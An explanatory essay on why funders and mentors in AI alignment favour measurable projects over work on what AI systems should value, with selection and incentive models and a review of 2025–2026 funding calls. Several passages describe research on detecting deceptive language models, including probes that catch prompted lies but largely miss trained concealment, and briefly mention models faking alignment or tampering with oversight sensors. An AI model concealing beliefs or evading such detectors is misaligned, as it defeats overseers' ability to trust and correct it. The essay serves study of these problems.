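# The preference of funders, mentors and employers for measurable AI alignment projects

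## What makes an alignment project easy to judge, and what is the dispute about?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, or in line with human values. Funders, mentors and employers largely decide which alignment projects go ahead. Some projects have a clear metric and a result within months, while others, such as working out what an AI system should value, have neither. Many people in the field think these decision-makers lean towards measurable work, and they disagree about whether that is good judgement or a bias.

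### Narrow and ambitious alignment

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) repeats the usual description of the field, which refers to human "intentions or values". That phrase covers two rather different aims. Narrow alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its users or developers intend on given tasks. Ambitious alignment means making it pursue the right goals or values overall, including where nobody has given it instructions.

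The contrast goes back to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who described two ends of a spectrum in *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*. At the narrow end, an assistant learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone. At the ambitious end, it learns the user's very long-term preferences well enough to keep pursuing them if the user died tomorrow. In *What is narrow value learning?*, Rohin Shah distinguishes the two by scope. A narrow method produces the wanted behaviour in some domain, with no guarantee outside it. If that domain includes every possible situation, the narrow and ambitious aims are roughly the same.

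Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three meanings of "alignment". One, Task Reliability, means that a system does what we want it to do, and is close to narrow alignment. The other two are avoiding harmful social trends and avoiding a takeover by AI systems with goals of their own. The paper points out that these aims can conflict. A model that hallucinates less does better on Task Reliability, but someone worried about takeover may mainly see a more competent system.

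Value specification is research on what an AI system should value, whose values count, and how to state or learn them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes a technical side of alignment from a normative one, roughly how to build values into a machine and which values to build in. He also separates six things that are often lumped together: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Somebody who tells an assistant to order cigarettes has given an instruction and revealed a preference, but has quite possibly acted against their own interest, so it matters which of these the assistant should serve. Gabriel argues that theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, and need not first find the true morality.

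*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds two problems to the choice of a target: finding out what people actually want, and coping with a target that changes over time. Value specification is therefore partly philosophical and partly empirical. The term also covers more technical work. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* lists under "value learning & specification" such techniques as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. This work concerns how a system learns values, and researchers can pursue it for years without asking whose ratings should count.

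### What makes a project legible

A legible project is one whose progress and success an outsider can judge from stated measures within a short time. Four features make a project legible:

- a metric that the proposal names in advance;
- a short cycle, so that each attempt shows within days or weeks whether it worked;
- a result that people outside the project can check, ideally by rerunning it;
- a known method, so that a newcomer can start at once and a reviewer can tell whether the schedule is realistic.

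All four come in degrees, and a project can have some without the others. For example, outsiders can check a mathematical proof, but nobody can promise to finish one by a set date.

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, the main question is whether a crisp metric improved. In normal science, reviewers ask whether the experiment was sound and whether the interpretation predicts anything new. Carlsmith puts mathematics in this group too, because people are good at checking it. In conceptual research, evaluators can only think about the work and argue.

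In its common, broader sense, conceptual research uses argument, definition or theory rather than experiments on models. Carlsmith defines it a little more narrowly, based on how the work can be checked. Einstein's work on relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside Carlsmith's category because mathematics and observation could test it.

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai applies "legible" to problems rather than projects, meaning that company leaders and policymakers can recognise them as unsolved. He argues that solving such problems may bring dangerous deployment closer. A problem can be legible in his sense without offering a project that is easy to judge, because people can recognise that it is unsolved without knowing how to measure progress on it.

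### Two proposals, six months in

Two invented proposals make the difference concrete.

The probe project lasts six months. A deception probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while it produces text) and scores how likely a reply is to be deceptive. The applicant will take a public collection of transcripts labelled honest or deceptive, set part of it aside as a fixed test set, and train probes on the rest. The goal is to catch 85% of the deceptive replies in the test set, up from 70%, while falsely flagging at most 1% of the honest ones. Real studies are designed similarly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) splits the statements in its lie detection case study 70/30 between training and test, and varies the amount of training data while keeping the test set fixed so that scores stay comparable.

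The value-conflict project is a three-year study of how an AI system should act when the people it affects have conflicting values, such as when it drafts a school curriculum for parents who disagree about religion. The applicant will compare candidate principles (follow the majority, look for a compromise, decline to take sides), test them on hard cases, and state the best one precisely enough for an engineer to use.

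After six months, the funder of the probe project has a measurement from before the work and one from after, along with code that a third party can run. The funder can judge these without knowing much about probes. The funder of the value-conflict project has perhaps two draft essays and a principle that the researcher tried and dropped. Dropping it may have been the best result of the six months or a sign of drift, and an outsider can't tell which. A specialist in moral philosophy could offer an opinion, but a second specialist might well disagree.

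The mentor is better placed to judge the trainee in both cases. On the probe project, the mentor can see in weekly meetings whether the trainee runs sensible controls and notices when test data has leaked into training. On the value-conflict project, the mentor can see whether the trainee finds awkward counterexamples and states an opponent's case fairly. Carlsmith notes that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as good work, even when they disagree on the answers. The mentor's evidence from this second project is harder to pass on, though, because an employer who reads the reference has to trust the mentor's taste.

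The probe project has given the new researcher dozens of attempts, each with an answer, and something to show at a job interview. The value-conflict project also provides feedback, since a counterexample can show in an afternoon that a definition fails. But with five-sixths of that project still to come, the researcher has no sign of whether the definition was worth attempting.

Being easier to judge doesn't make the probe project the more valuable of the two. Legibility concerns whether a project met its stated aim, which may be quite different from what people care about. Actual probe research shows both the strength and the weakness of legibility. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, reran a published probe that had a reported detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate. They found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold, and after they corrected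 it the rate was 73.2%. This is an example of the third feature, since outsiders could find the error only because they had the code.

The labels are the weak point. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. A model told to play a liar may just be following instructions. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned a fixed response to the name, without aiming to make Alice believe anything.

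Some evidence supports this worry. Cooney and colleagues compared models prompted to lie with models they had trained to conceal something, after verifying the hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on the first group but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the second, where 0.50 is chance. A detector that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the second group, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that appear in that reasoning. The probe project could therefore reach its 85% target and still leave it unclear whether the probe would catch the lies that matter.

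Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, regard this as true of alignment research in general. Researchers can't safely deploy a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so they study proxies, and they have no clear criteria for judging what a proxy result implies. On this view, even the most measurable alignment project requires a final judgement that no metric can settle.

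### Legible projects are not always narrow

Narrowness concerns what a project is for, and legibility concerns how well an outsider can judge it. The two are easy to confuse because narrow projects are often legible, but a project can have both properties, only one, or neither.

Lie detection with fixed test sets is narrow and easy to judge. The agenda on eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano and colleagues set out in 2021, is also narrow but hard to judge. It aims to get a model to report what it actually knows, and Carlsmith lists it as conceptual research. The early work consisted mostly of proposing training methods and then thinking of situations in which they would fail.

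Projects that study values can also be easy to judge. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) uses 115,000 pairs of prompts built from the controversy sections of Wikipedia articles, with the two prompts in each pair framing opposite sides of a public debate. A language model scores whether the model being tested keeps the same stance in both. Anyone can rerun the test, but it measures consistency, so a model that consistently held terrible values would score well.

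| | Legible | Hard for an outsider to judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow alignment** | Lie detectors with scores on fixed test sets, by Cooney and colleagues | The 2021 agenda on eliciting latent knowledge, in the list by Carlsmith |
| **Ambitious alignment** | A benchmark of whether a model's value stance stays stable, by Gupta and colleagues | The search for fair principles that people with different morals could endorse, by Gabriel |

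The lower left cell matters to the dispute because a funder could cite it as evidence that values already get their share of measurable work. *ToolAlignBench* (2026) comes closest to the value-conflict project. It tests AI agents whose safety training conflicts with the instructions of the organisation deploying them, for example over whether to report wrongdoing outside the organisation or only log it internally. The paper states that no single behaviour is correct. The benchmark records how models resolve the conflict but doesn't address how they should, which is the subject of the value-conflict project.

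Some evidence suggests that researchers often skip the second question. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Their sample probably exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because they drew it from papers that cite four well-known works on training models with human feedback, a technique built on preferences.

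### The two positions

The first position is that the preference for measurable work selects good projects and builds skilled researchers. Its supporters can cite Carlsmith's observation that people have judged empirical science and mathematics fairly well, while disagreement in philosophy and politics is widespread and persistent. He thinks conceptual work matters, but expects a great deal of experimental work could produce AI systems able to help with it. Christiano's defence of the narrow approach in *Ambitious vs narrow value learning* also supports this position. He argues that if AI systems reliably keep their users in effective control, people can go on deliberating about what they ultimately want. On this view, newcomers do best to start with projects where mistakes show up quickly and leave harder questions for later.

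The second position is that the preference leaves too few people working on value specification. A project like the one on value conflict does badly on all four features, so it is at a disadvantage with the funder, then the mentor, then the employer. Few people train in the subject, so few can judge the next proposal. Holders of this view doubt that the questions can wait. Christiano's essay also gives them some support, since he grants that it is unclear whether anything short of the ambitious approach solves the problem people ultimately care about. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of the literature, found that work on the normative side is comparatively rare and seldom developed into usable processes. This is consistent with the second position, but a shortage of good proposals could also explain the rarity.

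Much of the evidence on either side concerns conceptual research in general rather than value specification in particular. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual alignment research include methods for supervising strong AI systems, definitions of agency and defences against hidden backdoors, and hardly any of them ask what an AI system should value. Agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goals, agency and rational choice are, hardly addresses that question either. A funder could fund agent foundations generously and support no value specification at all. When a program closes its theory track, that is some evidence about the prospects of work without experiments, but weaker evidence about the prospects of work on values.

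Any census that starts from published papers will probably undercount the people whom supporters of the second position worry about. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, Arb Research admits that it tries to include early and illegible work but "mostly capture[s] legible work on legible problems".

Both positions can be partly right. Measurable projects may train researchers well and still leave hardly anyone working on values. If so, the disagreement is mostly about how long questions about values can wait.

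## Why would a careful funder or mentor prefer work that can be measured?

A funder who cares only about making AI safe can still end up backing mostly projects that are easy to evaluate. The simplest reason is that funders choose better when they can tell good proposals from bad ones.

### Picking a proposal with a noisy score

Suppose 20 proposals arrive and the funder can pay for one. Each has some true value for alignment, which the funder can't see. The funder scores every proposal and funds the one with the highest score. How good the winner turns out to be depends on three quantities:

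- s, the spread (standard deviation) of true value across the pool;
- r, the correlation between score and true value, which is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one;
- E(n), the number of standard deviations by which the highest of n scores tends to exceed the average, which is about 1.87 when n is 20.

Assume that value and score follow a joint normal distribution. A proposal that scores z standard deviations above average then has an expected value r × s × z above average, because part of any high score is luck or reviewer error. The top scorer sits E(n) standard deviations up on average, so:

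expected gain over the pool's average = r × s × E(n)

Now take two pools of projects with the same spread, s = 1. In the first, made up of projects like the deception probe from the previous section, the funder's score correlates 0.8 with a project's value. In the second, made up of projects like the study of value conflicts, the correlation is only 0.3. The gain is about 1.49 in the first pool and about 0.56 in the second. The winner beats its pool's average about 98% of the time in the first and about 72% in the second, compared with 50% for a random draw. These correlations are illustrative and don't come from real grant rounds, though studies of funding in other sciences give some idea of how well reviewers do.

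The value-conflict pool would match the probe pool if its projects had about 2.7 times the spread in value (0.8 divided by 0.3), or if its average project were better by about 0.93. Attracting more applicants hardly helps because E(n) grows very slowly. At r = 0.3, the funder would need more than a million proposals to reach a gain of 1.49.

So a funder can think that value specification matters just as much as lie detection and still expect more from a grant for lie detection. Someone who holds the second position can accept all of this but disagree about the spread. Perhaps most studies of value conflict lead nowhere, but a good one could shape the behavior of many AI systems. In that case, 2.7 times is not much to require. The formula allows for this, but a funder who can't judge individual projects of this type will also struggle to estimate how much they vary.

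The correlation, r, also depends on who reads the proposals. If bringing in a specialist in moral philosophy raises r from 0.3 to 0.45, the funder's gain from the value-conflict pool rises by half, to about 0.84. When a funder avoids the subject, fewer people learn to judge it, so the funder loses that improvement too.

Mentors make much the same calculation when they choose trainees, except that they estimate an applicant's future ability instead of a project's value. A coding test or an earlier experiment that the mentor can rerun probably gives a higher r than a promising essay does.

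### When the score tracks the metric

The calculation treats r as the correlation between the score and a project's value for alignment, but a funder can readily judge only whether the project will hit its metric.

Call the correlation between the score and success on the metric p, and the correlation between success on the metric and value for alignment q. If the score carries no other information about value, then r = p × q. With p fixed at 0.8 and 20 proposals, the funder's gain depends heavily on q:

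| q: metric and value | r: score and value | Expected gain (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 0.375 | 0.3 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.16 | −0.30 |

Once q falls below 0.375, the easily scored pool does worse than the value-conflict pool, even though the funder still predicts very well which projects will reach their targets. If q is negative, choosing projects by careful scoring gives worse results than choosing them by lottery. That could happen if the metric mainly rewards making a system more competent and the funder is most worried about a takeover by competent systems.

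A funder can't detect this from a good track record. If nine out of ten funded projects hit their targets, the funder has learned a lot about p and nothing about q. For example, the detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested did well on prompted lies but poorly on trained concealment.

Estimating q means judging what a proxy result implies, and Bowkis and colleagues see no clear criteria for doing so. A funder who limits a grant round to measurable projects therefore still makes one noisy judgement when choosing the metrics. Errors in scoring individual proposals partly cancel out over many grants, but a badly chosen metric affects every grant in the round.

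### What rewards do to a researcher's time

Measurement also matters after a grant is awarded, because researchers notice what earns the next one. The standard model of this is in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), a contract economics paper about employers who can measure some parts of a job better than others. Its running example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't cover.

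The same reasoning applies to a researcher on the probe project. Let m be the hours spent on raising the detection rate, which the funder can measure. Let u be the hours spent on checking whether the "deceptive" labels pick out real deception, which the funder can't. The researcher's cost of effort, C(m + u), depends only on total hours. Average pay is b + a × m, where b is a fixed amount and a is the reward for each hour of measured work. (The reward can be a better chance of renewal rather than cash.) The researcher chooses m and u to make this as large as possible:

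b + a × m − C(m + u)

Writing C′ for the cost of one more hour:

- an extra hour of measured work changes the total by a − C′(m + u);
- an extra hour of unmeasured work changes it by −C′(m + u).

The difference is a. Whenever a is above zero, the researcher gains by moving an hour from checking labels to raising the detection rate, and total effort stays the same. This goes on until u = 0. The researcher then works until the cost of another hour equals a. However small the reward is, and however much the label checks matter, the researcher does none of them. (The full model also includes a cost for bearing risk, but this doesn't depend on how the researcher divides the hours.)

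If a = 0, however, a flat salary does better than a bonus for measured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point. A researcher on a flat salary therefore still puts in some hours and doesn't mind how they are divided between measured and unmeasured work, so the funder can ask for the best split. Suppose the project's value is m × u and the researcher will work 40 hours a week on a flat salary. An even split gives 20 × 20 = 400. A bonus for measured work might raise the week to 50 hours, but all of them would go to measured work, giving 50 × 0 = 0. The paper proves more generally that if a job is worthless without some of the unmeasured work, flat pay beats any performance pay that is linear in the measure, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

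Another remedy, besides weak incentives, is to separate the jobs. When an employer can divide many small tasks between two workers, the best arrangement in the model gives one worker the easily measured tasks and strong performance pay. The other gets the hard-to-measure tasks, weaker incentives and a somewhat lighter load. This holds even if the two workers are equally able. In the probe case, one team might compete on detection rates while a salaried auditor examines the labels.

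In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, strong rewards do no damage when a job is purely measurable, because there is nothing unmeasured to neglect. That is a reason for a careful funder to like measurable projects, but not a reason to stop funding work that is hard to measure. Their solution always assigns someone to the hard-to-measure work as well, so a funder who pays only for measurable projects is following only half of it.

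With flat pay, however, a funder can't reward good work on value conflicts and has to rely on choosing the right person at the start, which the selection calculation suggests funders do badly. The paper offers a partial substitute in restricting what else people do with their time, and predicts tighter restrictions where performance is harder to measure. For example, a fellowship in value specification might forbid paid side work on benchmarks. This would keep the fellow's attention on the subject, but wouldn't help the funder find a good fellow.

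Holmstrom and Milgrom are open about the limits of their model. Employers can't always separate tasks, and the simple version treats every hour of work as interchangeable. In a more general version, where the worker does some of each task, the best reward for measured work rises with

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the marginal benefits of measured and unmeasured work, C₁₂ is how much doing more of one raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the marginal cost of unmeasured work rises. If the two tasks compete for attention, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward for measured work is lower, possibly negative. If measured work makes unmeasured work easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best reward is higher.

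Much of the disagreement about training depends on the sign of C₁₂, that is, on whether doing experiments makes conceptual work easier or harder. Running dozens of probe experiments may well help someone think clearly about what counts as deception, but it's less obvious that it would help them compare principles for a school curriculum. Rewarding people for experiments could therefore help conceptual research closely related to experiments and still draw people away from value specification.

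### Wentworth's selection model

A field can also drift towards easy problems without any single funder making a mistake. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) says this has already happened. He compares most of the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is, and he calls such work "streetlighting". He takes it as given that most researchers do this, links to arguments he and others have made elsewhere, and asks how the field got there.

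His account runs roughly as follows:

1. Student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, bring in newcomers. Most are fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. Wentworth thinks the core problems require about the technical skill of a physics postdoc, so most newcomers see no way to start on them.
2. Newcomers try a topic for a few months, through a program such as MATS or a short grant. Alice picks eliciting latent knowledge, comes to understand why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob picks debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge, and produces some small but tangible results.
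3. Bob feels that he is making progress, so he stays, and funders keep paying him. If Alice had persisted, she might have burned out, or her funders might have seen that she had no results and stopped.
4. The people who stay make up the surroundings of the next newcomers, whose friends and colleagues treat easy work as useful.

To illustrate how strong the effect can be with invented numbers, suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. In each round, 80% of those on easy problems continue, but only 20% of those on hard ones do. After one round, 40 people remain on easy problems and 10 on hard ones. After two, 32 and 2 remain, so 94% of the survivors work on easy problems. None of these numbers measures the value of the work. The survivors may also go on to mentor and review proposals, which Wentworth doesn't spell out but which fits his account. If they do, the next intake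 may not start at 50/50.

Wentworth adds a psychological mechanism he calls "flinching away". In his example, Carol starts work on eliciting latent knowledge and notices that a system could tamper with the sensors people use to check it, which would break the usual cycle of trial and correction. She sees no starting point, turns back to something easier within seconds, and justifies the switch afterwards, perhaps by saying that a simplified version is useful progress or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest.

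He also describes selection by AI companies, using the example of a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI. The executive hears from two safety thinkers, one of whom believes that alignment is incompatible with racing, and adopts the other's view as company policy. The executive chooses that view for its convenience rather than its measurability, and would do so even if both thinkers' work were equally easy to judge.

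The whole argument rests on invented characters and Wentworth's impressions of the field. The selection part is plausible because each person's decision is reasonable given their evidence. It also doesn't depend on the more speculative claim about flinching, since the field would still fill up with people like Bob even if he and Alice were both honest and clear-headed.

### Replies to Wentworth

A reader who later reviewed the post argued that much of this supposed streetlighting is people correctly prioritising tractable problems. On that view, Alice's exit looks like a success, because she tested a problem, found no way to make progress and moved to work where she could be more useful. People would leave hard problems for easy ones whether the reader or Wentworth is right, so the pattern can't be used to decide between them. Wentworth grants that the easy problems could turn out to be the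 right ones. The disagreement depends on whether anyone can make progress on the hard ones. He believes that some people can, especially physicists, but his evidence is his own impression of a group he admires, the attendees of ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.

A commenter added that researchers also fail in the opposite way, by sticking with a doomed approach for years. Theorists' lists of the core problems differ, so many theorists must be wrong about what those problems are. If specialists disagree this much, adding a specialist reviewer may not raise r much in the selection calculation.

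Another commenter objected that the researchers Wentworth criticises can defend their agendas. He thought about 90% of the alignment researchers he knew were doing work that looked good in terms of the central problem. He argued that if Wentworth were right, Wentworth should be able to convince these researchers that their agendas were doomed, and he was fairly sure this wouldn't happen. He also doubted that people flinch from hard problems, since the field rewards anyone who points out a new difficulty.

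Wentworth answers that somebody who is flinching will always find another justification. In his experience, people often admit that their work doesn't address the bottleneck but maintain that it is valuable anyway. He may be right about some of them, but if a good defence and a rationalisation look the same from outside, no defence could count against his view. The commenter's evidence is biased in the other direction, because people tend to know researchers whose work they already respect.

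Leo Gao argued that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth replied that he was complaining that the poor work is what spreads, not that it exists. Gao answered that this had been true of research on AI capabilities too. Many academics disliked making models larger because it wasn't novel, and they paid little attention to GPT-2, an early large language model from OpenAI, but the approach succeeded anyway. Wentworth then conceded that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. So at least part of his disagreement with mainstream researchers is about how much time the field has, rather than the direction of its research.

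Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel disagreed with Wentworth, though he helped to organise ILIAD and agrees that theoretical research is neglected and may prove crucial. He called blanket dismissals of mainstream work "silly" and defended several lines of it, including debate, which is Bob's topic. He also thought that antagonising mainstream researchers would make theory harder to advocate. He quoted Adam Shai's view that those who disagree with the mainstream should show that they can do better, and that turning an idea into an experiment or a working model is one of the main ways to catch oneself in a mistake. The second point is probably the best argument for measurable work in the exchange, because it concerns what researchers learn from a test as well as what funders learn. Someone pointed out in reply that mainstream research can be valuable and still be the wrong place for the next researcher,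 if theory is much more neglected.

Wentworth's description of who enters the field looks factually weak. A commenter writing from MATS's perspective said that only about 20% of participants in its last four or so programs were undergraduates, and that about half of those accepted were working professionals. Fewer applicants came through student groups than through personal recommendations, online posts or courses. This weakens the first step of the account more than the others, because a professional on a short grant also needs results within months.

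The account also applies only loosely to value specification. Alice's problem is narrow, and Wentworth proposes recruiting people with the skills of a physics postdoc and letting them form a largely separate community. Those skills might help a great deal with agent foundations, but they would help less with deciding how an AI system should treat parents who disagree about religion.

Someone suggested an easier remedy in the comments, which was to encourage researchers to publish their failures. Alice learned something about why her problem is hard, and if funders counted a clear account of that as a result, she would have had something to show for her months of work. Publishing failures would probably help her more than the researcher on the value-conflict project, because outsiders would still struggle to tell a useful failure on that project from aimless work.

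## What do funders of technical AI safety ask for?

Funders choose which subjects to invite before they compare proposals, and many publish that choice in a request for proposals, which lists the topics they want and the terms of application. These requests are good evidence of how funders regard value specification, because they don't depend on anyone's memory of why a proposal failed.

### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

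Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) is an especially detailed example. The funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. The funder aimed to reply within two weeks and decide within about two months. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and single projects from six months to two years. Research organisations could also apply for general support.

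The call lists 21 research areas in five groups:

- adversarial tests of whether models keep to their safety rules, and methods for making them safer (five areas);
- experiments on sophisticated misbehaviour, such as a model that pretends to be aligned during training (five areas);
- ways to read or steer a model through its internal workings (seven areas);
- theory that might justify trust in a model without trial and error (two areas);
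- conceptual work on risks, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence (two areas).

The funder marks its eight favourite areas with a star, and seven of these mainly involve experiments on models. It marks three areas with a dagger, which means that it will hold proposals there to a high bar and encourages applicants to choose other areas if they can. Both areas in the last group, "Conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI" and "New moonshots for aligning superintelligence", have a dagger. The invented deception-probe project would fit under "Activation monitoring", which has neither mark.

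Open Philanthropy describes the topics on the list as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and expects its priorities to change. It doesn't present the list as a ranking by importance.

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the 21 areas, explains the daggers by saying that conceptual work on AI risk is promising in the abstract but has historically attracted more interest than its tractability justifies. It adds that Open Philanthropy "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals".

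These reasons call for different responses. If a subject is intractable, even a well-chosen project will probably achieve little, and better reviewers won't change that. A lack of expertise means a low r in the selection calculation, which specialist reviewers could raise.

The third dagger marks "More transparent architectures", an engineering topic, and the guide gives the same two reasons for it. Applicants must eventually build a language model at least as capable as a small existing one and check whether it is easier to interpret. A dagger therefore marks a topic where the funder doubts the field's prospects and its own judgement, not simply one that lacks experiments. The marked topics happen to include most of the conceptual work on the list.

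For daggered topics, the guide requires evidence about the applicant in place of some of the evidence about the project. Applicants who want to study the nature of agency need a strong record of progress in philosophically difficult subjects. Moonshot applicants need a record of progress in a hard field with limited feedback loops, and a case that their agenda allows some real-world feedback. This may be the best a funder can do when it can't judge the idea, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage because they have no such record. Moonshot applicants can at least request a planning grant of three or six months to write up the idea, consult advisers and look for partners.

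### Theory and fundamental research in the call

The eighth starred topic is theoretical. The task is to use the structure of a model's activations to estimate the probability of terrible behaviour that is too rare for random testing to find. Open Philanthropy calls the topic a favourite for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds, but prefers test cases in which brute-force sampling can still find the true probability, so that researchers can check their estimates. This suggests that the funder is more comfortable with theory when an outsider can score the result.

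The other theoretical area, on why neural networks learn some solutions rather than others, has no star. Here the guide states a general preference for answering questions about today's language models with thorough experiments "wherever possible", rather than with mathematics or theorising. It acknowledges that experiments can't answer everything, especially questions about every input a model could receive, but it still requires theorists to verify that real neural networks don't commonly violate their claims.

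Open Philanthropy also explicitly aims to fund fundamental research. It doubts that existing techniques will keep working on systems far more capable than people, and it wants a more principled theory of how AI systems behave. It admits that such research often takes years or decades to become useful, but thinks it could still prove useful if dangerous systems arrive slowly, if society slows their development, or if AI assistants speed up the research.

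This is fairly strong evidence that the funder cares about more than quick results. But the theory it hopes for would predict what an AI system will do, and even a perfect prediction wouldn't establish what the system should do.

### Does any area ask what an AI should value?

None of the 21 areas does. The main risk the call addresses is that an AI system might develop goals that conflict with those of its developers and users, so most of the topics are about whether a model follows the developers' rules, with the rules themselves taken as given.

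The guide states this preference explicitly in one area. Open Philanthropy would rather study behaviour that developers clearly tried to forbid than "edge cases in which it's genuinely unclear how the model ought to behave". That makes sense for testing whether developers can instil a rule at all, because a clear violation is better evidence. But the value-conflict project consists almost entirely of such edge cases.

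The closest area is "Black-box LLM psychology", which studies what language models choose to do when they have several options. Its questions include whether models have goals that persist across situations, and where their moral decisions differ from those of a person in the same role. As an example, the guide gives a paper on how models handle conflicts between honesty and helpfulness. A researcher could probably win a grant in this area to measure how models respond to parents who disagree about religion, but the description doesn't cover working out how models should respond.

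The area on conceptual clarity also mentions values, but only in connection with how an AI system might represent them separately from its beliefs, a question that belongs to agent foundations rather than value specification.

Open Philanthropy expected to fund some research outside its listed categories, so a proposal on value conflicts could still have received funding. But it gave priority to work within those categories, so such a proposal would have been at a disadvantage.

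Coefficient Giving's newer calls cover subjects other than technical safety. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance had a deadline in January 2026. A call on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning closed in February, and Coefficient Giving then began winding down the fund behind it. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertises a further $10–30 million for work on AI, health and wellbeing, with a focus on poorer countries.

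The 2025 list still seems to be the funder's latest set of technical topics, but that may soon change. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes a fellowship placement with the funder's technical team, lists writing part of a future call among the possible tasks.

### How other funders compare

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of research, allows more time. Its 2026 call offers up to $1 million, or $1–5 million and sometimes more in its ambitious tier, over one to three years. A three-year study of value conflicts would at least fit the schedule. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that companies often have weak incentives to pay for foundational safety science, especially when the benefits are widely spread or slow to arrive.

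The call aims to explain and forecast misalignment, to develop measurements and interventions that generalise, and to oversee systems whose work people can't check directly. None of these aims concerns which values an AI system should have. But applicants have some freedom, because Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), the research agenda behind the call, presents its questions as guidance rather than a complete list.

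Schmidt Sciences also lists common reasons why proposals fail, including proposing a benchmark or evaluation without a credible argument that it measures what matters. This policy is more careful than simply preferring projects with numbers, because it asks applicants to defend q, the link between the metric and real value in the selection calculation, as well as their chance of hitting the target. Applicants proposing the probe project would have to explain why its "deceptive" labels identify real deception.

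Another common failing is promising to "explore" a subject without specifying concrete activities, experiments, analyses and baselines. The value-conflict applicant can name the principles to compare and the cases to test them on, but would have trouble naming a baseline. Schmidt Sciences also expects applicants to state what people would learn if the project failed, which could help conceptual researchers whose principles turn out not to work.

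The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has made more room for theory. It runs the Alignment Project, a fund backed by several governments, companies and philanthropies. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says that the institute deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. They include:

- complexity theory, for formal guarantees and impossibility results about UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* calls "scalable oversight", or weaker supervisors checking stronger systems;
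- learning theory, for how training shapes what a model does in new situations;
- game theory and economics, including UK AISI's questions about how limits on an AI system's reasoning affect its behaviour;
- cognitive science, for errors in human supervision.

Another strand has the opposite emphasis. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* seeks to turn conceptual challenges into "concrete, measurable tasks".

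The awards match this emphasis on theory. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. One project, led by economists at Yale and MIT, studies how rules, incentives and memory could shape AI behaviour. Another, at Stanford, tests a training method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. The announcement puts the total available from the partners at £27 million, while UK AISI's later *The Alignment Project* lists more than £27 million as already awarded. The institute now thinks it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026.

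Of the calls, UK AISI's is the best counterexample to the claim that funders avoid theory, but it is weaker evidence that they support work on value specification. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* limits the scope to preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and designing systems that don't attempt them. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* refers to aligning AI with "complex human values", but it describes the problem as training that may fail to instil the intended goals.

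UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* asks how to stop human judges from introducing systematic errors into training, and lists "moral blind spots" among the causes. To identify a moral blind spot, a researcher needs some view of what the judge should have noticed. A philosopher could reasonably argue that this work requires value specification, even though the strand treats the problem as human error.

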